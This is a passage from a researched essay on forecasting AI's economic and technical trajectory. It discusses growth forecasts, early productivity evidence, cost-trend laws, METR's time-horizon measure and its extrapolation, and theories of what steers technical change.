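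The timing of the tests also matters. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, which would be a clear positive result on Nordhaus's test. But nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so an economist who ran the tests in 2026 could get the same negative result in the modest and extreme scenarios. A negative result therefore rules out only an explosion that has already begun, although a positive one would be strong evidence that growth was about to change.

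### What economists expect

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) compares Epoch AI's suggestion of growth above 20% a year with Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years.

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it can affect by the saving on each, as Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* explains. He starts with roughly a fifth of American work tasks and assumes that firms can profitably automate about a quarter of these soon, which leaves 5% of all tasks. A saving of about 14% on those tasks would raise TFP by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, the figure that Karger and colleagues report for him.

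Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got about ten times as much. Jones and Tonetti report Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.7 percentage points a year, while Karger and colleagues report it as a range of 0.5 to 1.3. A tenfold increase doesn't require extreme assumptions. As an illustration, if AI affects 40% of tasks instead of 20%, firms automate half of those instead of a quarter, and they save 35% instead of 14%, the answer is ten times as large, though no input is more than two and a half times its original value.

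Neither result has much bearing on explosive growth. Acemoglu (2024) covers only the next decade, and only existing technologies and improvements to them. He thinks it is basically impossible to predict with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. Aghion and Bunel start from estimates of what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do, and note that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. The formula adds up savings on a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the feedback loop that explosive growth depends on.

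Karger and colleagues instead surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Respondents first forecast American growth based on their overall expectations, then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. The scenarios separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about its economic effects.

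The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts and 1.7% in long-run ones. Klement notes in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that AI adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth over five years in the moderate scenario. The answers for the rapid scenario are harder to explain. The economists predicted growth of only 3.5% in 2050, even though by 2030 AI in this scenario outperforms every freelance software engineer, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

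They might be right, since regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use, as Karger and colleagues told respondents. But twenty years is a long delay for machines that cost no more than the people they replace. In their overall forecasts, economists also cited historical base rates as a reason to expect little change. To the extent that respondents based their answers on steady growth in the past, the survey isn't independent evidence for steady growth.

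Karger and colleagues find that forecasters disagree about the long run mostly because they expect very capable AI to have different economic effects, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will exist. The average economist gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Better evidence of AI progress might therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

People who work in AI give much higher numbers. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several, including Dario Amodei's 10 to 15% a year, and points to an essay that calls double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet made that August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side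 wins if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033.

At odds of 4 to 1, the break-even probability is 20%, which isn't anyone's forecast. The bet looks attractive to the first side if they think the chance is higher than 20%, and to the second if they think it is lower. The first side may need more confidence than that, because an extra $100,000 would matter less in an economy growing so fast. The peak clause excludes rebounds from recessions, which could produce a large one-year rise without new technology. American output grew at such a pace in 1941, 1942 and 1943, when the government mobilised the economy for war.

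Elon Musk has made a bolder guess that will be tested sooner. He wrote in September 2026 that AI would roughly double US GDP growth to 4% in 2027, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

### The effect so far

AI can raise measured output in two ways. Building data centres counts as investment right away, and people who use AI may later produce more per hour. Only the second effect resembles the mechanism in the growth models, and so far it has been small.

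In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that data-centre investment has risen sharply enough to push up memory-chip prices and contribute to overall inflation. AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

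The effect is small partly because most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though adoption is growing quickly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American firms and also found that use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported larger productivity gains than those measured. They may be overestimating the benefits, or the measurements may be missing improvements in quality.

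Investors are more confident than the output figures justify so far. Federal Reserve economists (2026) reported in July that financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show limited signs of a broad transformation. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which projects the US federal budget, also added a productivity adjustment to its baseline for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the government is counting on gains that may not arrive.

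Korinek and colleagues say the muted labour-market data could mean either that AI's economic effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun. Output data from 2026 can't show which is right, but they are evidence against predictions that the AI of 2023 or 2024 would transform output within a couple of years.

### Steady growth as evidence about AI

Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread without permanently raising the frontier growth rate above 2% a year. This record supports the weak-links argument, so a forecaster who expects AI to be another powerful tool, making people better at some tasks and leaving the rest to them, should expect growth to stay near 2%.

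We can learn almost nothing from the same record about when AI will be able to replace researchers and workers. As long as people remain essential to research and production, the ideas model gives steady growth whether such AI arrives in 2030, in 2100 or never, so steady growth doesn't favour any of these cases. Forecasting the date requires evidence about AI itself.

Steady growth is relevant to how quickly the economy would respond once the technology existed. If transformative AI means growth of 20 to 30% a year, it could arrive long after machines first match people at most tasks, because the last few tasks would still limit output. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations that delay lasts decades, but in Epoch AI's model growth accelerates sharply while people still do most tasks.

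Growth could continue at 2% even if AI had a large effect. If human research effort stopped growing now, total factor productivity growth would halve by about 2050 without AI, and growth in output per person would eventually fall from about 2% to 1%. If American output per person were still growing by 2% in 2050, AI might account for half of that growth.

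## How well do trends in particular technologies predict?

Economic growth is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive, so many forecasters extrapolate trends in the technology itself, such as the price of computation. Some of these trends have held steady for decades, while others changed soon after they were identified.

### Adams and Kurzweil

In 1904, Henry Adams estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, it would have grown nearly 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025. World coal output rose about tenfold over that period, and even with much better power stations, the useful power from coal has grown far less than Adams's trend implied.

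The limit of 2025 that Fisher and Severini cite came from a different calculation. In a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams divided history into phases and assumed that each lasts for the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17.5 years and the next about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last another century, in which case the next two phases would last 20 and 4.5 years and end around 2025. The rule isn't based on measurements, and its results depend on the unit of time. If the 300-year phase is counted as 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years, instead of 17.5.

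The inventor Ray Kurzweil had much better data, mostly on computer hardware. Under his "law of accelerating returns", any single technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-curve. But each technology builds on earlier ones, so he expects a series of ever steeper S-curves that together look exponential. This explains how computing could keep improving as engineers moved from valves to transistors and then to chips. It also requires a new technology to be ready whenever an old one levels off. Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

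Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecasts did well at first. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second by 2009, and by then graphics cards costing less than $400 were faster than that. For 2019, he predicted 20,000 trillion calculations a second for $4,000 in 1999 dollars, which was too high by a factor of ten or more, depending on what counts as a calculation.

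Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate for the economy than for hardware. In 2001, he claimed that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, growth exceeded that rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004 and 2021, and 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the deepest one since the Great Depression came about seven years later.

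In 2024 Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle". He argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. By one estimate he cites, Facebook earned about $8 billion in the United States, while the time Americans spent on it was worth about $230 billion even when valued at the minimum wage. But if such large improvements in computers could fail to appear in GDP, improvements in AI might too.

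### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had described a different pattern in 1936. The cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. As general rules about costs, the two laws are:

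- Moore's law: cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(−mt)
- Wright's law: cost after *x* units = cost of the first unit × x^(−w)

In Moore's law, costs fall at a constant rate *m* over time. In Wright's law, they fall as cumulative production grows, and *w* determines how much each doubling of cumulative production reduces them. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart while production grows steadily. If total production to date grows by 25% a year and *w* is 0.32, the cost falls by about 7% a year, as it would under Moore's law with *m* at 0.07. If that growth drops to 5% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by only 1.6% a year, whereas Moore's law still predicts 7%. Under Wright's law, a buyer with enough money can also bring the price down sooner by paying for more production.

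In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared six forecasting formulas, including Wright's law and Moore's law, using cost and production data for 62 technologies in areas such as chemicals, energy and computer hardware. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good, because production had usually grown exponentially. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead they forecast, so the error itself grew at an increasing pace.

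The Second World War allows a better test, because governments ordered weapons for reasons unrelated to falling prices. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied wartime production in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* and attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to the passage of time, so each law seems to explain about half of the fall.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how far to trust such forecasts. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, which falls by a steady amount each year plus or minus a random shock. As in Roodman's growth model, shocks don't fade, so a forecast should start from the latest cost and not from a line through the whole record. In the simplest version of their model:

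expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/n)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and *n* is how many years of data went into estimating the trend. The term *τ* comes from new shocks accumulating over the forecast period. The term *τ²/n* comes from error in the estimated rate of progress, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast looks. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks ahead by the same number of years as the data cover.

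If *K* is 0.15 and the forecaster has ten years of data, the typical error is a factor of 1.2 after one year, 2.0 after ten years and 3.2 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on 53 technologies by forecasting each from short stretches of its past. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors followed nearly the same distribution for all of them.

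These results are impressive, but both studies cover technologies successful enough for someone to keep recording their prices, and Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 others that had not clearly improved. The results also concern the cost of things that already exist, and predicting what a solar panel will cost in 2040 is easier than predicting when someone will first build a machine that can do a scientist's job.

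### Sudden jumps and long-sought goals

Technologies can also improve much faster than their past trends suggest. AI Impacts searched nearly forty historical trends for sudden jumps and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. It found ten clear cases in which a single advance equalled more than a century of progress. The first nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Other examples were the first transatlantic telegraph and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures.

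The ten cases overstate how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts looked for trends where people suspected a jump. A record on some measure may also have little practical importance. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship and lost a great deal of money. For AI, a century of progress is also too high a threshold. On a measure that doubles every seven months, it amounts to about 170 doublings, so a jump of only two or three years' progress could matter enormously and still fall far short.

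Where there is no curve to extend, a forecaster can ask how often people achieve comparable goals. Davidson did this for human-level AI in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He treated each year since 1956, when AI research became a field, as an attempt with an unknown chance of success. To choose a starting value, he considered ambitious goals that scientists have openly pursued, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. His central value was a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. Each failure then lowers the chance a little:

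chance of success next year = 1 / (300 + number of failed years)

After 64 years without success, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success the following year was 1 in 364. The chance of at least one success in the 80 years to 2100 is 80/443, or 18%. Other versions count researchers or computing power instead of years. Davidson's central estimate, in his 2021 post for Open Philanthropy, was about 20%.

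AI has improved enormously since then, but the simple formula counts only failed years. Adding the five from 2021 to 2025 lowers the chance by 2100 from 18% to 17%. People who follow AI's progress have instead raised their estimates. In January 2026, FAI reported that the forecasting website Metaculus had a forecast of 2033 for "strong AGI". The versions based on research effort are more reasonable now, because they count the huge recent expansion of AI research as many extra attempts. Davidson's number is best seen as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about AI's progress.

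### METR's time horizon

For AI, forecasters most often extrapolate from the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how heavily people rely on it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 because models often had the knowledge to carry out each step of a task but couldn't complete many steps in sequence. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model could do it. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely on those that took more than four hours.

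METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, a model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

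The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model can reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

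### Extending the horizon

If the horizon doubles every *D* days, the time until it reaches a target is:

time = D × log₂(target / current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it found three doubling times, depending on which models it included.

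| Models included | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 1.8 years (late 2027) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months (mid-2027) | 2.6 years (autumn 2028) |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months (early 2028) | 4.0 years (early 2030) |

The 12-hour figure includes a March 2026 correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but all three doubling times predate it. The correction is at most about a third of a doubling, so corrected doubling times would probably be slightly longer. A bigger problem is that METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and both targets in the table were far beyond that limit.

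METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

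These results allow only a rough check of the table, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. Starting from 12 hours in February, the three doubling times predict horizons of about 62, 36 and 25 hours for early September. A working week, about 40 hours, is closest to the middle row. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach one-month tasks around April 2027 and one-year tasks around May 2028.

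METR's original trend did much worse. In early 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about six hours in September 2026. The forecast was more than six times too low after a year and a half, mostly because the rate changed.

Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests that, in a forecast two years ahead, error in the estimated growth rate adds about as much uncertainty as all the new shocks combined, because the 89-day figure rests on about two years of data. A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer raise one type of training spending so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

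Reanalyses mostly support the rate of growth more than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, which would shift every date in the table by about four to eight months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take.

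A tenfold increase in human time may also not mean the same increase in difficulty at every point on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's January figures, models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of the fast growth in those years therefore came from the choice of scale, but that doesn't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards.

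### Bends in the curve

A straight extrapolation also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Some forecasters expect doublings to get shorter. They argue that a system able to do anything a person can would have no upper limit on task length, and that the horizon can reach infinity in finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 36 months. With a 5% reduction, they would take 72. A few years of noisy measurements aren't enough to distinguish 5% from 10%, or from zero. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve.

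METR also thinks fitting an S-curve would be premature because the trend shows no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where the trend levels off. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it isn't evidence that the trend won't level off.

The best evidence for acceleration comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded AI development, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If horizons also grew twice as fast, every waiting time in the table would halve.

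However, outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

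### From test tasks to real work

Even a horizon of a year would not amount to transformative AI. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon isn't enough for AI to automate jobs. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer with little background knowledge, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. Nearly all the tasks involve computing, and METR expects horizons across the whole economy to vary by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

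Records from AI companies suggest the gap is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models complete 80% of real research tasks only when the tasks take a person no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. If real work improved as fast as METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half. But Naam finds much slower progress at OpenAI between June and October 2026, so he expects the gap to keep growing.

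OpenAI's own figures support him only in part. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Putting each pair of figures into METR's curve, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives the following rough horizons:

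| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Models became much more capable of long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. This may be because many failures have little to do with length and come from problems such as vague instructions or broken tools. Researchers may also assign harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because there are only two points behind each curve, though the October figure agrees with Naam's 16 minutes.

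Tasks that depend on judgement show a similar lag. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are still improving at this type of work. METR rated the newest ones borderline and those from a year earlier clearly inadequate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

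Such weaknesses could limit growth, and an average score hides them. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

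## Who or what steers technical change?

A technical trend lasts only while people keep working on the technology, so anyone who extrapolates one needs some idea of why that work continues. Technological determinists think existing knowledge largely settles what comes next. Many economists point instead to prices and market size, while other writers point to a few corporations, government agencies or powerful individuals. In practice, these views differ mainly over how easily a single decision could end a trend.

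### A fixed sequence

Karl Marx linked the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that the mills had to come in that order. He thought no society could reach steam power before mastering hand-powered machinery, or nuclear power before mastering electricity.

His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology mostly advances in small steps, and that scientists can say in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He thought the order came partly from the stock of knowledge and partly from manufacturing skill. Hero of Alexandria, for example, described a steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and in the eighteenth century Watt and Boulton still struggled to fit the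 piston to the cylinder.

The jumps that AI Impacts found count against the claim about small steps, though the physics behind nuclear weapons built up gradually before explosive power jumped. Heilbroner also conceded that his sequence applies only to societies that want productive technology, and that rewards and policy influence where those societies apply it. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England but failed to catch on in either. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He thought determinism applied especially well to the period when markets had released technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary.

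Heilbroner wrote that a fixed sequence of discoveries doesn't let anyone predict when they will happen. A determinist might know that machines able to do a scientist's job will follow cheap computing without knowing whether they will arrive in 2030 or 2100. Anyone who extends a trend to a date must also assume that society will keep up its effort, and Heilbroner's theory doesn't include that assumption.

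### How often do inventors coincide?

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

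The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) noted that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out multiple discoveries, those made independently by more than one person, over the previous century and a half. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered.

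Merton's own figures allow a rough check. With Elinor Barber, he studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Suppose every idea that is ready to be found gets a random number of discoverers, with an average of *μ*. Under the usual formula for such counts, the Poisson distribution:

ideas with three discoverers / ideas with two = μ / 3

The figures give 51/179, or 0.285, so *μ* is about 0.85. At that value, 21% of ready ideas would have two or more discoverers, 36% would have one, and 43% would have none. This estimate is crude because researchers stop looking once somebody publishes, so the data omit some people who would have succeeded. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton used the Ogburn and Thomas list and found inventors to be nearly interchangeable, as one would expect if inventions were inevitable. But even if inventors are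 interchangeable, they can leave many ready ideas undiscovered.

*How common is independent discovery?*, from New Things Under the Sun, collects studies that estimate how often researchers independently make the same discovery, which lists of famous coincidences can't show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had lost a race to publish at least once, but only 1.2% had already lost one on their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit protein models in a confidential database before they publish, and researchers used these records to find that two teams had done the same work on 2.9% of proteins. American patent disputes over who invented first imply a rate of only about 0.02%.

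If the chance of somebody else making a given discovery is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, it is only 12%. The higher rate is more plausible for ideas whose value is obvious in advance. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one.

Machines that can do human work are an obvious prize of this sort. If five groups pursue them, each with an independent 10% chance of success per year, the first success takes 2.4 years on average. If one group gives up, the average rises to 2.9 years. But if all five depend on the same funder or chip supplier, one decision could stop them all.

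Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence that a technology was inevitable when the inventors shared the same influences. Inventors who want the same prize, read the same papers and take money from similar backers will tend to invent the same things at about the same time, even if technology could have taken many other paths. Bell and Gray, for example, had both been trying to send several messages at once down one telegraph wire, an improvement telegraph companies would have paid handsomely for.

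Wars offer a test of what steers research, because they cut scientists off from one another. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of the First World War in which the share of citations to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike with each year of fighting. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, an American, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet mathematician about it. The Soviet mathematician's colleagues had done a great deal of work on such problems.

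*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay that favours inevitability, concedes that a convincing proof would require re-running history. The long isolation of the Americas, which Kremer used as a test, comes closest. Farming and cities appeared there too, but the Incas ran an empire without wheeled transport or writing. *No True Scotland* collects other surprising differences between premodern societies and argues that technology has more viable branches than people assume. New Things Under the Sun takes a sensible middle position, that the main trunk of technology is robust but the smaller branches are not. This supports expecting many groups to find the broad capabilities of AI, but not expecting a particular method to keep improving at its recent rate.

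### Prices and markets

Expensive American labour helped interchangeable parts succeed. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks offered a general explanation for such cases, proposing that when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Wilfred Salter later objected that a firm gains just as much from saving a pound on materials as from saving a pound on wages, so high wages alone don't explain why it would concentrate on saving labour.

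Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) answers this by asking which inventions would earn their owners the most. Suppose inventors can develop machines for skilled workers, of whom there are *H*, or for unskilled workers, of whom there are *L*. In his model:

profit from skilled machines / profit from unskilled machines = (price ratio)^k × (H/L)

The price ratio compares what skilled and unskilled workers produce, and *k* is a constant above 1. If the number of skilled workers rises, two things happen:

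- Their products become cheaper, which makes machines for them less profitable. This price effect favours whichever group is scarce.
- More people can use machines for skilled workers, which makes those machines more profitable. This market-size effect favours whichever group is plentiful.

The stronger effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which here measures how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Once inventors have fully adjusted, the technology available to skilled workers relative to unskilled workers is proportional to:

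(H/L)^(σ − 1)

The market-size effect is stronger than the price effect if *σ* is above 1 and weaker if it is below 1. The table shows what happens when *H*/*L* doubles, with every ratio starting at 1.

| σ | Relative technology | Relative wage, technology fixed | Relative wage, technology adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 2.83 | 0.76 | 1.41 |

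When *σ* is 0.5, inventors focus on making unskilled workers more productive, because unskilled work now limits what everyone else can produce. This also helps skilled workers, whose work depends on unskilled work, and the relative skilled wage ends at 0.35 instead of 0.25. When *σ* is above 2, the relative skilled wage rises even though skilled workers have become more common. Acemoglu used this result to explain why American graduates' pay pulled ahead from the 1980s while their numbers were growing.

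The car industry is a good test because fuel prices differ between countries, so carmakers are affected differently depending on where they sell. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) compared firms' patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars with their patents for combustion engines. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents for the cleaner cars and roughly 6% fewer for combustion engines. Firms also tended to stay with the technology they had worked on before. Governments that tax fuel heavily may also support clean cars in other ways, so fuel prices might not explain the whole difference, but its direction matches Acemoglu's theory.

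The same reasoning applies if computing power plays the role of skilled workers and people play the role of unskilled ones. Suppose computing power grows tenfold relative to the workforce. If *σ* is 1.5, technology for using computers becomes 3.2 times as good relative to technology for helping people, and the trend reinforces itself. If *σ* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.32 times its original level, because inventors gain more by speeding up whatever people still do slowly.

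In this theory, no single person steers technical change. If one company abandons AI, the customers remain and another company has a reason to serve them. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend in AI as long as the expected market keeps growing faster than the cost of research. Weak demand, expensive electricity or a heavy tax could alter the trend. Since the carmakers tended to keep developing the technologies they already knew, even a temporary change in prices might have lasting effects.

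### A few powerful actors

John Kenneth Galbraith thought markets had already lost much of this power to large corporations. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he compared Ford's first car, which reached buyers about four months after the company began in 1903, with the 1964 Mustang, which took three and a half years to prepare and cost nearly $60 million in design and tooling. A firm that commits so much money so early can't rely on the market to provide buyers. According to Galbraith, its managers and engineers plan by controlling prices, shaping demand through advertising and seeking government contracts.

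Another Ford, the Edsel, is the obvious counterexample to Galbraith's account. The company planned and advertised it lavishly in the 1950s, and buyers rejected it. Critics also doubted that large firms were the main source of new ideas. An article from FEE, a free-market foundation, describes the common belief that invention had moved into corporate laboratories and become a matter of design, and introduces an inquiry to test it. *The Sources of Invention* (1958), by John Jewkes and two colleagues, examined about sixty important inventions and traced more than half to individuals working outside such laboratories. Galbraith is more convincing about costly development than about the original idea. His account suggests that a trend in AI would be steady while firms carry out plans they have already paid for, but could stop abruptly if customers refused the result.

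In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble examined a single choice in much more detail, between two ways of automating American machine tools after the Second World War. Record-playback taped a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them, while numerical control followed instructions that programmers wrote in an office. Noble argued that numerical control won largely because the Air Force paid for its development and bought the machines for its contractors, and because managers wanted to take control of the work away from machinists.

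Noble's best evidence is that a working alternative, which recorded a machinist's movements on tape, received far less support. The main objection is that the Air Force needed aircraft parts with complicated curves, which no machinist could have cut by hand for the tape to record. Even if Noble is right about the motives, machine tools would have become automatic by either method. His case shows that powerful buyers can influence the direction of a technology, but it gives little reason to think they decide whether automation happens.

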